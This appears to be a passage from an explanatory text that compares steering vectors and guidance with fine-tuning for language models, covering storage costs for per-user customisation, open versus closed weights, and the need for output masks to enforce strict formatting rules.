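Guidance is most attractive when the goal changes often. A company that revises its policy every week would have to retrain each time, and few versions might last long enough to justify the computation. Even then, bias-only training is a serious alternative when examples or a checkable reward are available, since training on Syed's smallest dataset took only minutes.

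When many users want different things from the same model, steering vectors take much less storage than fine-tuned copies. Separate fully fine-tuned copies of a 14.7-billion-parameter model for 1,000 users would need about 29 terabytes at two bytes per weight. Vectors of the kind that Sinii and colleagues trained would need about half a gigabyte in total, and a server could keep one frozen model in memory and add each user's vectors while processing that user's text. LoRA add-ons are larger than these vectors but much smaller than full copies. Vectors handled exact wording badly, so whether one can capture a user's preference needs testing.

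Fine-tuning is the better choice when a model handles many queries with the same stable goal, especially if guidance would mean generating many drafts for each query. A developer can start with guidance, find out whether the goal is right, and then fine-tune the model on the guided answers. If the reward is faulty, this also trains the fault into the model, so it makes sense to check the answers with a different judge first.

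If a company keeps a model's weights closed and offers no fine-tuning service, people outside it can use only text-based methods and whatever settings the developer trained in. The company can use any method. If it releases the weights, it can't make other people run its guide alongside the model, so any default behaviour it wants must be in the weights, although others can train that behaviour away.

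Rules that must hold without exception require a check or a mask during generation, however much the model has been trained. Fine-tuning can make a missing bracket very rare, but at an error rate of one in 100,000, a service that writes a million JSON files a day will still produce about ten broken ones.
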